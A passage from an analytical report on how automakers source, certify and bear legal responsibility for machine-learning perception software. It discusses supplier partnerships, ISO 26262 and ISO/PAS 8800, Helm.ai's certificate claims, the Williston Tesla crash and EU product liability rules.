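In conventional sourcing, an automaker sends its written requirements to several vendors and picks one, often on price. An interviewee in the study by Heyn and colleagues called this the "dream world" of sourcing managers and said it was close to impossible for machine-learning software. After each round of training, the automaker and supplier may want to change the data or the requirements, and under an ordinary contract each change can reopen commercial negotiations. The interviewee's company had therefore chosen suppliers partly for their willingness to talk and adapt, even when others were cheaper or possibly more accurate.

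The automakers struggled to define success. A requirement might be that the system never misses a pedestrian, but no module can meet that, and it gives developers little guidance. One engineer described breaking such demands down until each component had a feasible requirement. Automakers also pressed suppliers for better-defined quality metrics, which one supplier-side interviewee admitted were very hard to come up with.

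Automakers and suppliers also limited what they shared. Suppliers treated development details as intellectual property, and an automaker might see them only in joint reviews at the supplier's site. Firms were also reluctant to share in-house tools, which helps explain why tools came first in the business vote. Participants combined their own tools with open-source ones, which are easier to share legally.

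Frequent contact was needed partly because of the operational design domain (ODD), which, according to a system safety engineer, the developers did not fully know at the start. They looked for events that triggered unsafe behaviour, changed or restricted the function, and repeated this until the remaining events were acceptable. Automakers also wanted to know what data the supplier had used, because they expected to have to prove due diligence if a case went to court.

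Heyn and colleagues therefore recommend avoiding conventional sourcing for data-intensive development and accepting that a data specification can only be developed iteratively. Their evidence for partnerships is the participants' preferences and the reasons they gave. The study did not compare joint projects with purchased components, so it does not show whether partnerships cost less, finish sooner or produce fewer errors.

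### The case for a finished component

An SEooC supplier works alone towards a written handover, which is the practice these participants were trying to leave behind. If developers discover the ODD by trying the function in a vehicle and restricting it, the supplier has to do this with a vehicle it chooses itself. The limits it finds then depend on that vehicle's camera position, brakes and other sensors. If an automaker's first tests reveal a weakness at night, it also has no agreed way to ask for more night images, whereas a joint project could settle this in its development interface agreement.

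However, Heyn and colleagues did not study SEooCs, and their argument applies most directly to software that is still under development. A supplier could go through the iterations with its first customer and then offer the result to others as an SEooC, so later customers would get a module that had already been through a real vehicle project. The first customer's car would become the assumed context, and the manual would have to describe it in enough detail for the others to see where their cars differ.

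Confidentiality is a strong reason to keep the written handover. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of autonomous driving companies for *My Precious Crash Data*, asking why these companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. The records reveal how a company improves its models, which employees saw as a competitive advantage. Sharing was politically difficult even inside a company. The study concerns disclosure to outsiders such as competitors, researchers and regulators. It explains a supplier's reluctance, but does not show that the supplier would also refuse a paying customer under a confidentiality agreement.

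Some automakers may not receive the raw sensor data they need for their own checks. *Privacy-Aware Sharing of Raw Spatial Sensor Data for Cooperative Perception* (2025), a technical paper on vehicles that pool their sensor data, asserts that the vast majority of automakers get only processed data from their suppliers, who want to protect their intellectual property. An automaker without raw data could not easily replay its own recordings through a new version of the module. It could negotiate for raw recordings from its test cars, which would let it measure the module's errors without seeing the supplier's training data.

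The other reason is that the supplier can reuse its work. A supplier with ten customers would need ten partnerships, each with its own meetings, data requests and possibly its own version of the model. It would also have to keep each automaker's recordings and plans from that automaker's competitors. With an SEooC, the supplier does the common work once and each customer checks the differences. This saves effort only if the differences are few enough to describe in a document, which is more plausible for a traffic-sign detector on similar cars than for a full perception system in robotaxis and lorries.

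### ISO/PAS 8800 in the workplace

ISO/PAS 8800 sets dataset requirements that could give the firms some of the common ground they lacked in 2022. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld studied whether companies use it. They interviewed twelve practitioners and researchers, eight of them in Sweden, and then six more people, three of them in Sweden, to evaluate their proposals. Interviewees had often heard of the specification or read it, but they described no formal framework for applying it in their organisations.

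Companies are waiting to adopt ISO/PAS 8800 partly because the law does not require it. The text will also change, so processes built around the first version will have to be revised. One participant described a "chicken and egg" problem in which the specification needs industry experience to mature, but industry is waiting for it to mature. An automaker that asks a supplier for ISO/PAS 8800 evidence may therefore be asking for documents that the supplier has no established way to produce.

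Because so few participants had worked with the specification, the thesis relied partly on their experience with ISO 26262. One participant said that the standard's software analysis requirements could be senseless, given the millions of ways software can fail, and that nobody followed them although everybody claimed compliance. This is one person's opinion, and the thesis included no review of compliance documents. Still, the comment gives automakers a reason to ask for the analyses behind a supplier's claim.

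The proposals described where AI tools could help suppliers and automakers conform to ISO/PAS 8800. The six evaluators considered data management the most suitable task for automation and deriving AI safety requirements the least suitable. An SEooC supplier derives those requirements without a real vehicle, so it has the least information for the step that most needs judgement. The evaluators wanted people involved throughout, mainly because someone has to be accountable.

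### Retraining, new sensors and vehicle variants

A written handover also has to stay accurate as the module and the car change. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They use "requirements debt" for the backlog that builds up when teams change a system faster than they update and verify its requirements. For instance, a retrained model may not behave as its specification describes. When an automaker fits a camera with a different resolution or range, engineers have to recalibrate the software that combines the sensors' data, which becomes less reliable if they don't. The study did not measure how often either happens.

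One machine learning engineer said that it is acceptable for a new version to get worse at something if it improves at something more important. A team working on one car can make that trade-off, but a supplier with several customers has to decide whose priorities count, since better detection on motorways is little help to an automaker whose vans drive mainly in city centres. The supplier could let that automaker stay on the old version, but would then have to maintain both.

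Requirements also vary by market. An engineering manager told Saeeda and Abraham that Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, had once been the only such test to consider, but that countries were now getting their own adjusted versions. The researchers warn that this leaves firms with several sets of requirements and duplicated testing. A supplier that wants to sell one module everywhere would have to show which results carry over from one country to the next.

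Participants in the thesis by Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld described the same burden inside the vehicle. They were discussing integration rather than dealings with suppliers, but an SEooC has to fit into the same cars. One said that companies can't test all their variants and have to take risks. If a control unit fails after five years, the software in its replacement must still work with the software in all the other units. The thesis recommends offering fewer, better-defined variants, which is a decision for the automaker's management. That change would also make a supplier's assumptions easier to check.

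Another participant expected future cars to have four or five zones with much tighter integration, which would require engineers to develop hardware and software together. A supplier could still finish a perception module in advance for such a car, but only if the automaker set the interfaces and computing resources early and did not change them.

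## What certificates, a crash and the law show about responsibility

At least one supplier now sells perception software with an SEooC certificate. In June 2025 the Californian start-up Helm.ai presented Helm.ai Vision, which combines images from several cameras into an overhead map of the car's surroundings. In *Helm.ai Announces Level 3 Urban Perception System with ISO 26262 Components*, the company said the testing firm UL Solutions had certified components of the system to ISO 26262 at ASIL B(D), as software SEooCs for "Level 2+" systems. Helm.ai offers the whole product for both Level 2+ and Level 3.

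These levels come from the engineering association SAE International, whose scale runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and corrects mistakes. At Level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over when the system asks. At Level 4, the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Companies use "Level 2+" for advanced Level 2 systems, which the driver still supervises, but the term is not on the SAE scale.

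Moving from Level 2+ to Level 3 changes the hazard analysis because the driver has less chance to prevent a crash. An attentive driver may still brake for a lorry that the camera has missed, but one reading a message probably won't. Mohan (2018), in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, describes this loss of the human fallback as a main reason why automated vehicles need more rigorous design. Werling and colleagues add that the required ASIL generally rises with the number of hours a year an automated driving system is used. An automaker building a Level 3 car therefore needs to recheck any requirements that a supplier assumed for Level 2+ before using them.

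### What Helm.ai left out

Helm.ai did not name the certified components or state whether they include trained neural networks. A perception system also contains conventional code, which an assessor can examine with established methods. A certificate for that code alone would be little evidence of how well the system recognises pedestrians.

The company also gave no assumed operational design domain (ODD). It said the system handles dense traffic and varied roads in "several international regions", which does not tell an automaker whether it covers snow or unlit streets. Helm.ai said only that its training uses large-scale unsupervised learning from real driving, which needs fewer manual labels. It did not say in which countries, in what weather or with which cameras the driving was recorded. It listed hardware from Nvidia, Qualcomm, Texas Instruments and Ambarella, but did not say which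 of these platforms the certificate covers.

A press release would not normally contain all this information. Helm.ai referred to a safety manual for integration, where a customer may find it. Anyone without the manual cannot tell how much of the perception task UL Solutions assessed.

It matters whether the certificate covers networks, because much of the usual software assessment does not work on them. O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, a talk for the certification company exida, listed techniques that assessors cannot directly apply to typical AI models, including tracing a requirement to the part of the network that fulfils it, using code coverage to look for unintended functions, and testing the building blocks one by one. Assessors can still test the whole model from outside, but the result depends on whether the test data represents the roads where the car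 will drive.

O'Brien recommended identifying the factors in the data that most affect a model's behaviour, and checking that the model is used only within the range of those factors in its training data. For an SEooC, the supplier would have to name the factors and the automaker would have to check that the model is used within their range. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open how to meet its requirements, so two certifiers could accept quite different evidence for similar networks.

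### What ASIL B(D) leaves to the automaker

Helm.ai's components are graded B(D), so they meet only part of a requirement rated D, and the automaker must supply a second, independent element. Werling and colleagues point out that each element must also comply with the initial safety requirement. If the requirement is to detect a stationary lorry ahead, a radar that filters out stationary objects does not qualify as the second element, even if it is independent.

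Helm.ai promotes its product as reducing the need for lidar, a laser sensor, in systems up to Level 2+. An automaker that leaves out lidar on this basis could use radar or a second camera channel instead. Glare from a low sun can affect both camera channels even if they run different software. Sriram (2025) reports in the Reuters article *Honda-Backed Helm.ai Unveils Vision System for Self-Driving Cars* that industry experts consider other sensors critical as a backup because cameras perform poorly in low visibility. Glare can blind a camera that is working as designed, so the automaker has to analyse this weakness under ISO 21448.

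An ASIL grade does not include a detection rate. O'Brien described a consensus that engineers analyse hardware quantitatively and software qualitatively. Two modules certified to ASIL B(D) could therefore miss very different numbers of pedestrians, so an automaker comparing them would need test results for each driving situation.

An ASIL also applies to a function in a vehicle. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* gives the example of heating hardware that warms the cabin and clears the windscreen. Cabin comfort needs only ordinary quality management, but clearing the windscreen needs more, because a driver who can't see is in danger. Similarly, a camera module might display speed limits in one car and trigger emergency braking in another. The module would have the same certificate in both cars, but the automaker using it for braking would have far more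 to check.

### How the claim grew

Others left out some of the limits when they reported the certificate. In *Honda-backed Helm.ai unveils camera-vision-only AV stack*, an article in the trade magazine Automotive World, Burnett wrote that Helm.ai Vision had achieved "ASIL-B certification for SAE Level 2+ and Level 3 autonomy". This describes the whole product as certified rather than its components, drops the (D), and extends the certification to Level 3, which Helm.ai had not claimed. Honda Xcelerator Ventures, Honda's programme for start-ups, kept the word "components" and the full grade but left out the restriction to Level 2+.

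Helm.ai made the mistake easy by putting "Level 3" and "ISO 26262 Components" in the same headline. It was more careful in a February 2026 announcement reproduced by Honda Xcelerator Ventures (2026). There it offered Helm.ai Driver, a larger product that also plans the car's path, for Level 2+ immediately, and described Level 3 and 4 versions as "ISO 26262-certifiable". The term refers to a future certification, which would need its own assumptions about a driver who is not watching.

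The same announcement described a drive in Torrance, California, where the software steered on streets it had not been trained on. Helm.ai presents this as evidence that automakers can use the product around the world without collecting data in each city. One demonstration in the company's home state is weak evidence, and it does not replace a list of the countries and conditions for which the supplier has test results.

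### Helm.ai and Honda

Honda's plans changed several times after the certification. Sriram reported in June 2025 that Helm.ai was working to put its technology into the Honda 0 Series, electric cars due in 2026 that would let drivers take their eyes off the road. The certificate covered only Level 2+, so it would not have been enough for eyes-off driving.

Helm.ai and Honda signed a multi-year joint development agreement in July 2025. According to *Helm.ai and Honda Motor Co. Agree to Multi-Year ADAS Joint Development*, Helm.ai contributes its driving software as well as models that label data automatically and generate simulated scenes. Honda (2025) said in October that the work would use an AI architecture covering everything from perception to control of the car. The company aimed to launch the system in North America and Japan around 2027. Honda Xcelerator Ventures' *Honda to Release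 AI-Equipped Autonomous HV and EV Developed with Helm.ai* describes a system that the driver supervises.

Then, in March, Honda (2026) cancelled the 0 SUV and 0 Saloon planned for production in the United States, mainly because demand for electric cars was falling. In May, Honda (2026) said it plans to launch its next generation of driver assistance in 2028 and put it into more than 15 models over five years. It did not mention Helm.ai in that briefing.

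The cancellation of the 0 Saloon shows an advantage of an SEooC. Because the certificate is based on an assumed vehicle rather than on the 0 Saloon alone, it remains usable if the next car fits the assumptions. By 2028, however, the certificate will be about three years old and Helm.ai will probably have retrained its networks, so the automaker will need to know which version UL Solutions assessed.

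Honda also chose a closer arrangement with Helm.ai than buying a finished module. This fits what Swedish practitioners said in interviews about preferring partnerships, although Honda is an investor in Helm.ai and had worked with it since 2019. Other automakers that license the software may get less access to its developers.

### Certificates for processes, sensors and software

UL Solutions also gave Helm.ai a Level 2 rating under Automotive SPICE, which assesses how a company develops software. According to *Key Safety Milestone*, the company's announcement, this level requires planned and monitored projects with controlled work products. The rating is unrelated to Level 2 driving automation, and a well-run project can still produce a detector that performs poorly at night.

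The first certificates under ISO/PAS 8800 also covered processes. SGS's *Geely Auto Awarded First Global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI Safety Certification* (2025) reports the certification of the Chinese automaker Geely's AI safety processes. TÜV Rheinland (2026) certified the management processes of the research and development centre at Dongfeng, another Chinese automaker. An automaker with such processes should be better at examining a supplier's data, but neither certificate approves a particular perception module.

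Certified products exist, but they are not close equivalents of Helm.ai's. LEDinside (2025) reported an ISO 26262 ASIL B certificate for Hesai's ATX lidar. A lidar measures distances, so the automaker still needs software to decide which of the measured points belong to a cyclist. *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (Cox, 2026) describes the first product certificate under the AI specification and links it to secure, real-time communication between a vehicle's electronics.

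The Korean company StradVision, which sells camera perception software called SVNet, is a closer match. StradVision (2022) announced an ISO 26262 certificate for functional safety management, saying the company had met the standard's requirements throughout SVNet's development and management. In a later press release, StradVision described the company "and its software" as certified. That wording could lead a buyer to think an assessor had approved the software itself. An automaker can avoid this mistake by asking for the certificate and the assessor's report and checking them for the software version, assumed use and excluded functions.

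### The Williston crash

A crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016 led Tesla and its camera supplier to argue publicly about what a component was for. A Tesla Model S drove under a lorry's trailer as the lorry turned left across a divided highway, killing the car's driver. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was controlling the car at 74 miles per hour. Neither the system nor the driver braked.

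The Israeli company Mobileye had supplied the camera's processor and image-recognition software. After the crash became public, Mobileye said the automatic emergency braking of the time was designed to prevent rear-end collisions. The lorry was crossing from the side, and the company said its systems would not detect such vehicles for braking until 2018.

Tesla answered that it had designed Autopilot itself, combining its own technology with components from other firms. It said the car could brake for any obstruction in its path if the radar confirmed what the camera detected. It said the brakes had not engaged at Williston because of the trailer's high white side and a radar signal resembling that of an overhead sign.

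The two accounts are compatible because Mobileye described the limits of its component, while Tesla described a vehicle function that combined the component with radar and Tesla's own software. An automaker may extend a component's use in this way, but it then has to show that the combination works in the new situation.

The firms also gave conflicting accounts of their discussions about hands-free driving. In September 2016 Mobileye said it had warned Tesla not to allow it, and that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had assured the company that drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla disputed this account and said Mobileye was reacting to Tesla's development of its own vision software. The hands-on requirement Mobileye described amounts to an assumption of use, but neither company called the component an SEooC or published a safety manual that would let outsiders check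 what they had agreed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not decide liability, completed its report in September 2017. It found that the car's systems were not designed to identify a lorry crossing the car's path and did not identify this one. It gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time.

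The Board also named Autopilot's operational design as a contributing factor, because it allowed the driver to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. Tesla's manual advised using automatic steering only on limited-access highways, but the car let the driver switch it on on roads with cross traffic. The Board therefore recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

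This recommendation is relevant to any perception module with a list of excluded conditions. If the supplier excludes crossing traffic, the automaker can add another sensor or prevent the function from operating on roads with junctions. If the automaker instead just repeats the exclusion in the owner's manual, the driver has to enforce it, and relying on the driver failed at Williston.

### Type approval in the European Union

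Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, an automaker needs type approval from a national authority before it can sell a new car model in the EU. The automaker is responsible to the authority for every aspect of the approval procedure and for ensuring that the cars it builds match the approved type, even if other firms did some of the design and construction. If a car does not conform or presents a serious risk, the automaker must correct, withdraw or recall it as appropriate and inform the authorities.

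An automaker cannot transfer these duties to a supplier by citing an SEooC certificate. A supplier has similar duties if it obtains type approval for its own component, but an ISO 26262 certificate is not a type approval. TÜV Rheinland suggests that evidence produced under ISO/PAS 8800 may be relevant to both type approval and product liability. This is plausible, but the firm sells the audits that produce such evidence.

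Suppliers can also prepare for approval through audits based directly on EU law. Mobileye (2026) reported that the testing company TÜV SÜD had spent a year reviewing the supplier's safety management for Level 4 driving against Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles. The text describes the result as a formal recommendation for an audit report, although the headline calls it a certification. An authority would still have to approve the vehicle.

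### Product liability

Type approval concerns the automaker's duties to public authorities. Someone injured by a defective car can seek compensation under the EU's product liability rules. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Two cars with the same perception module could fall under different rules if one reached the market shortly before the cutoff and the other a month later.

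The new directive expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but need not prove negligence. The automaker is liable for a defective car. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the automaker integrated the component and it made the car defective. Where both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the firm that pays can seek a contribution from the other.

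A component maker has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the car or to instructions from the automaker. An SEooC supplier usually receives no such instructions, so it would have to rely on the car's design, for example by showing that the automaker mounted the camera where the wipers don't reach. A manual that required the camera to be mounted in a wiped area would be useful evidence.

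Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict it. A supplier that never tested its module in fog would struggle to use this defence, because the effect of fog on cameras is well known.

Courts judge whether a product is defective by the safety people are entitled to expect, considering its presentation, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use. If a supplier limits a component to Level 2+ in its manual but advertises the whole product for Level 3, a court could find that Level 3 use was foreseeable. The person injured in the crash has also never seen the manual, and a contract between the two firms cannot limit that person's rights.

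A manual could affect a dispute in several ways:

| Situation | What the manual could help to prove | What a court would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The automaker ignores a mounting requirement | The car's design caused the fault | Whether correct mounting would have prevented the crash |
| The module misses a pedestrian in conditions that the manual covers | The module fell short of its specification | Whether this miss makes the module defective, since no detector is perfect |
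| The manual excludes thick fog, but the car keeps driving in it | The automaker knew about the limit | Whether the supplier stated the limit clearly enough to apply |
| The manual omits a weakness that the supplier found in testing | The automaker received incomplete information | Whether the weakness contributed to the injury |

A court may see the manual even if both firms want to keep it confidential. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A supplier of neural networks therefore has a reason to keep its test results and a record of how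 it selected its data.

Liability can also continue after the sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect was caused by a software update within its control, or by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If a supplier retrains a module and the new version misses more cyclists at night, the supplier can't use the certified version's good results as a defence.

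Automakers and suppliers can still divide the cost by contract. The directive specifically allows an automaker to waive its right to recover compensation from a small software company whose component was defective. A start-up might ask for such a waiver before supplying a perception module, because one serious crash could cost more than the company is worth.
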